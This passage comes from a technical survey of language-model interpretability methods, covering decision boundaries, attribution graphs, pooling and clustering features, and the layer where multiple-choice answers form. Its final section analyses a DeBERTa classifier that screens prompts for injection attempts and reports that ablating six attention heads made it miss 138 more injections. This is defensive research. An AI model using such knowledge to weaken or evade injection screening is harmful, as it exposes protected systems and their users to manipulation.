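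| Fine-tuning on 1,000 other classification tasks | Smoother, if the training changed the embedding or attention layers rather than only the output layer |

Because these changes are controlled, they give causal evidence about what moves the boundary, but they don't identify the internal steps that make it irregular. The benefit of training the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, suggests that the irregularity comes partly from how the model encodes numbers. The numbers 0.49 and 0.51 are close in value, but the model receives them as different strings of tokens.

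Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness mainly from plots, and their models are now old. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) mapped boundaries for newer models, though on different tasks. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. The researchers described all 1,920 combinations in words, so the model's answers gave its whole boundary over those combinations. When they reworded the prompt in 50 ways, Llama 3.3 70B's predictions stayed stable except in a narrow band around the boundary.

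This is not a replication of the 2024 result, because the models relied on general knowledge about income rather than on labelled examples, and because a boundary can keep its position under rewording and still be irregular. It is still unclear whether current models draw smoother boundaries from examples.

Mayne and colleagues also used the complete maps to check how well seven models could explain their own predictions. They asked each model to edit an input so that the model's prediction would change. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but on the three tasks its edits exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the dataset's span. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models' average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, because many of the edits stopped short of the boundary. Researchers therefore still need to test a model to find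 where its boundary lies.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a local explanation of the computation behind one prediction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in five steps:

1. Train a replacement for part of the model. Language models alternate between attention, which moves information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. A cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
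2. Fit the replacement to the prompt. Add back the errors that the transcoder makes on this prompt, and fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values.
3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight aₛ × w(s→t), where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection.
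4. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.
5. Change a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

For the input (0.9, 0.8), the hidden units in the two-line network output 1.7 and 0.7, and their weights in the score are 1 and −2. Multiplying each output by its weight gives edges to the score of 1.7 and −1.4, and adding these to the constant −0.5 gives the score of −0.2. A feature's incoming edges in an attribution graph add up to its input in the same way.

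One graph explains how an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activated features for writing that word's first letter in the right place. Those features supported a group of features that promoted "DAG".

Without the corrections in step 2, the best replacement for this model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were all ones that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the corrections, the two models' outputs match by construction, so this agreement is not evidence that their mechanisms match. Step 5 provides causal evidence about the mechanisms. The responses in that step generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

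Because step 2 fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show which information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. The word "National" hardly appears in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects the attention patterns. A graph also explains a token's score rather than the difference between that score and the runner-up's. As with gradients, tracing the difference would describe the boundary more directly.

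The target of the graph can also be the score of a linear probe, such as one that detects toxic text. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trace such scores in the paper *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* For the toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next token. Removing the features that appeared only in the token's graph changed the next token on every prompt and left the probe score at 101.8. This is causal evidence that the model can detect toxicity through features that hardly affect its next word. However, excluding the features that both graphs share makes such a clean separation more likely. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token on 25% of prompts.

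### Weights that hold for every prompt

An edge in an attribution graph combines an activation, which depends on the prompt, with a connection strength. In the two-line network, the weight from h₂ to the score is always −2, but the edge is −1.4 at (0.9, 0.8) and zero at (0.4, 0.4), where h₂ is off. Reading the weights directly could give a global explanation of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues used these weights, which they call global weights, successfully to study how a model adds small numbers, but generally found them harder to interpret than the graphs.

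The main obstacle is interference. A transcoder can have millions of features, but they write to a space with far fewer dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. For example, if three features write along unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, a unit that reads along the first also picks up −0.5 times each of the other two. If those two features are never active at the same time as the unit, the −0.5 weights have no effect on any prompt, but they look like real connections in a list of weights. An attribution graph omits them because inactive features have no edges.

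Attention is another obstacle. How strongly a feature at one token influences a feature at another depends on how much the second token attends to the first, which varies from prompt to prompt. Only paths that bypass attention have fixed weights, and even those depend on the normalisation factors. A table of fixed weights therefore leaves out much of the interaction between tokens.

### Pooling graphs over several prompts

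Researchers can look for features that recur in the graphs of many prompts instead of reading the weights. Palit and colleagues found that their probe graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core of features, which became active early and persisted through the network.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, give an explicit rule for pooling over rephrasings of one fact. They first edit the fact in the model's weights, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Each feature's score reflects how much its activation and its influence on the answer change. Pooling then works as follows:

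1. Within each prompt, add up a feature's scores over all token positions, because rephrasing moves the words.
2. Divide by the prompt's median score.
3. Discard features that become more active in some phrasings and less active in others.
4. Combine the m scores Φ₁ to Φₘ with a power mean, ((1/m) Σ Φₚ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ determines whether a feature with consistent scores across phrasings ranks above one with a single high score. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 4 on the first and 0 on the rest. With ρ = 1/2, their combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the consistent feature ranks higher. With ρ = 2, they are 1 and 2, and the order reverses.

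Friedman and Song released this rule without evaluating it, so there is no correlational or causal evidence that pooling improves the explanation. Their causal tests used features chosen from single prompts. Over 24 edits, activating the top 5% of features that had appeared after the edit raised the new answer's score by 9.98, while activating the same number of features chosen by influence alone raised it by 5.90. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well.

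Their results also show why recurring features must be interpreted with care. One feature was among the 15 highest-ranked in 12 of 25 edits, most of them about unrelated facts. Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the editing procedure rather than any fact. Pooling can average out effects specific to one phrasing, but not a bias that affects every graph. They also cite work on toy models with known mechanisms that casts doubt on whether cross-layer transcoders find the right circuits.

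### Grouping features automatically

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers usually merge features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand, and several methods from 2026 automate this.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes each feature by two lists. One gives each input token's contribution to the feature's activation, and the other gives the feature's contribution to the score of each likely output token. For every pair of features, the method computes the cosine similarity of the input lists, a, and of the output lists, b. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b). If two features respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, with a = 0.9 and b = −0.8, their similarity is zero, whereas averaging a and b directly would give 0.05. The method averages the harmonic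 means over all prompts in which both features appear, then applies spectral clustering.

They tested it on questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, using individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as features. Before any intervention, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. With 64 clusters, no pair within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means on the same lists.

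| Cluster set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| Promotes the names of capital cities | "Texas" becomes the top answer, with 93.4% |
| Responds to Dallas and Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| Suppresses southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

These interventions are causal evidence for the clusters' labels. Removing most of the other clusters individually had little effect, which may mean that they are irrelevant or that other clusters can compensate for them.

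In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features with fixed rules. They run the model on a few related prompts and record the word on which each feature is most active. They put a feature that is always most active on "Texas" in the "Texas" group. If a feature is most active on small words such as "is" or "the" just before "capital", they put it in the group that promotes "capital".

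To test the groups, they suppressed the groups for one fact and amplified the groups for another, then checked whether Gemma-2-2B gave the second fact's answer. The random features in the table matched the groups in number of features and in distribution over layers.

| Question | Pairs of facts | Success with groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
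| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The gap is strong causal evidence that the groups contain relevant features. But the success rates are inflated, because Birardi and Paulo kept the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair and searched for an intervention strength that worked. In a smaller comparison with groups made by a person, the automatic groups redirected 40 of 49 answers and the manual groups redirected 38.

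Language models can also search collections of graphs for interesting cases. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5.4 rate 1,000 annotated graphs, reviewed the ten most promising by hand, and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma-2-2B was predicting which award category followed "Academy Award for Best" in a sentence about a film. Each likely category had its own group of features, so the graph shows several candidates competing for the next token. Without an intervention on these groups, the evidence for this competition comes only from attribution.

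### Clusters of features and clusters of inputs

These methods cluster features, whereas the cluster paths and Mapper components of earlier sections cluster inputs. Both kinds of clustering can be applied to a table of activations with one row per prompt and one column per feature. Clustering the rows groups prompts that the model represents similarly, while clustering the columns groups features that play similar roles.

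Researchers can run a straightforward causal test on a group of features by switching it off, but they have to group prompts to see which ones share an ambiguity. They could combine the two approaches by clustering prompts with small margins, finding which groups of features are active across each cluster, and switching off those groups to see whether the answers change.

### The layer where a multiple-choice answer appears

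In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) clustered inputs to find the depth at which a model's answer forms. They gave five models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and recorded the representation of the prompt's last token at every layer. They then measured isotropy, which is high when the representations vary about equally in all directions and low when they vary mostly in a few.

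In every model, isotropy rose through the early layers, then dropped sharply between two consecutive layers. At the same point, questions with the same correct answer letter began to cluster. The table gives results for one benchmark, ARC-Easy. The adjusted Rand index measures how closely four k-means clusters match the correct letters.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy when reading the answer from the layer | Adjusted Rand index |
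|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 → 27 | 26% → 68% | 0.19 → 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 → 15 | 29% → 71% | 0.08 → 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 → 24 | 33% → 96% | 0.16 → 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 → 17 | 47% → 89% | 0.25 → 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 → 19 | 58% → 78% | 0.31 → 0.61 |

Across models, tasks and prompt formats, accuracy was higher when isotropy dropped more steeply (rank correlation of −0.84 between the change in isotropy and accuracy). This evidence is correlational, and easy questions, for example, could produce both clear clusters and correct answers.

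Coskun and colleagues also tested causation by removing the ten directions of greatest variance from the representations just after the drop, which made the remaining variation more even. Accuracy fell by up to 40%, whereas the same operation in the three preceding layers hardly affected it. Qwen3-8B lost little accuracy because its clusters formed again in later layers.

The test shows that something in those ten directions matters, but it may not be the drop in isotropy. The centres of four answer clusters span at most three dimensions, so the ten directions could easily contain the answer. Removing it would lower accuracy regardless of any change in isotropy. A better control would even out the variation while preserving the differences between the answer clusters.

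The sudden change may also mark when the answer reaches the last token rather than when the model computes it. A single attention layer can copy an answer from other positions. Coskun and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the choice of answer to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Measuring the other token positions would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Three clusters of benign verdicts

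Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that screens prompts before they reach a large language model. It labels each prompt as benign or as an injection, an attempt to override the model's instructions. The classifier, a 12-layer DeBERTa model, is much smaller than the models it protects and has only two classes, so it has an ordinary decision boundary.

Bouger and colleagues give each attention head an influence score with three factors: how far the head's output pushes the decision towards "injection", the head's share of its layer's attention output, and the layer's share of the total. Negative scores favour "benign". They add the scores of all heads to get one number per prompt. For correctly accepted benign prompts, the distribution of these numbers had three peaks, so they split the prompts into three clusters with k-means.

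| Cluster | Prompts | Median length in characters | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 2,112 | 2,103 | Long, structured prompts, often questions with answers |
| C1 | 11,377 | 313 | General instructions |
| C2 | 6,942 | 115 | Very short prompts and small tasks such as translation |

The three clusters overlapped when the sum covered only the early layers. They separated gradually as more layers were added, and were distinct once the sum included all 12. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the classifier can classify an input as benign through different balances of opposing signals.

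The final separation is guaranteed because k-means divided the prompts by the same total. Only the gradual approach to that separation is informative, and this evidence is correlational. Prompt length also differs greatly between the clusters, which could change the heads' contributions without any change of strategy. But length can't be the whole explanation, because 14% of the prompts in the "short" cluster have over 1,000 characters, compared with 9% in C1.

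Bouger and colleagues ran a causal test on the benign prompts as a whole, not on each cluster. Removing the six heads with the most influence on correct benign verdicts reduced the number of those verdicts by only 9, but the classifier missed 138 more injections. The heads therefore affect the classifier's decisions, but the test doesn't show that they produce the benign verdicts. Removing the leading heads of each cluster separately, and comparing prompts of equal length, would test whether the three clusters depend on different mechanisms.
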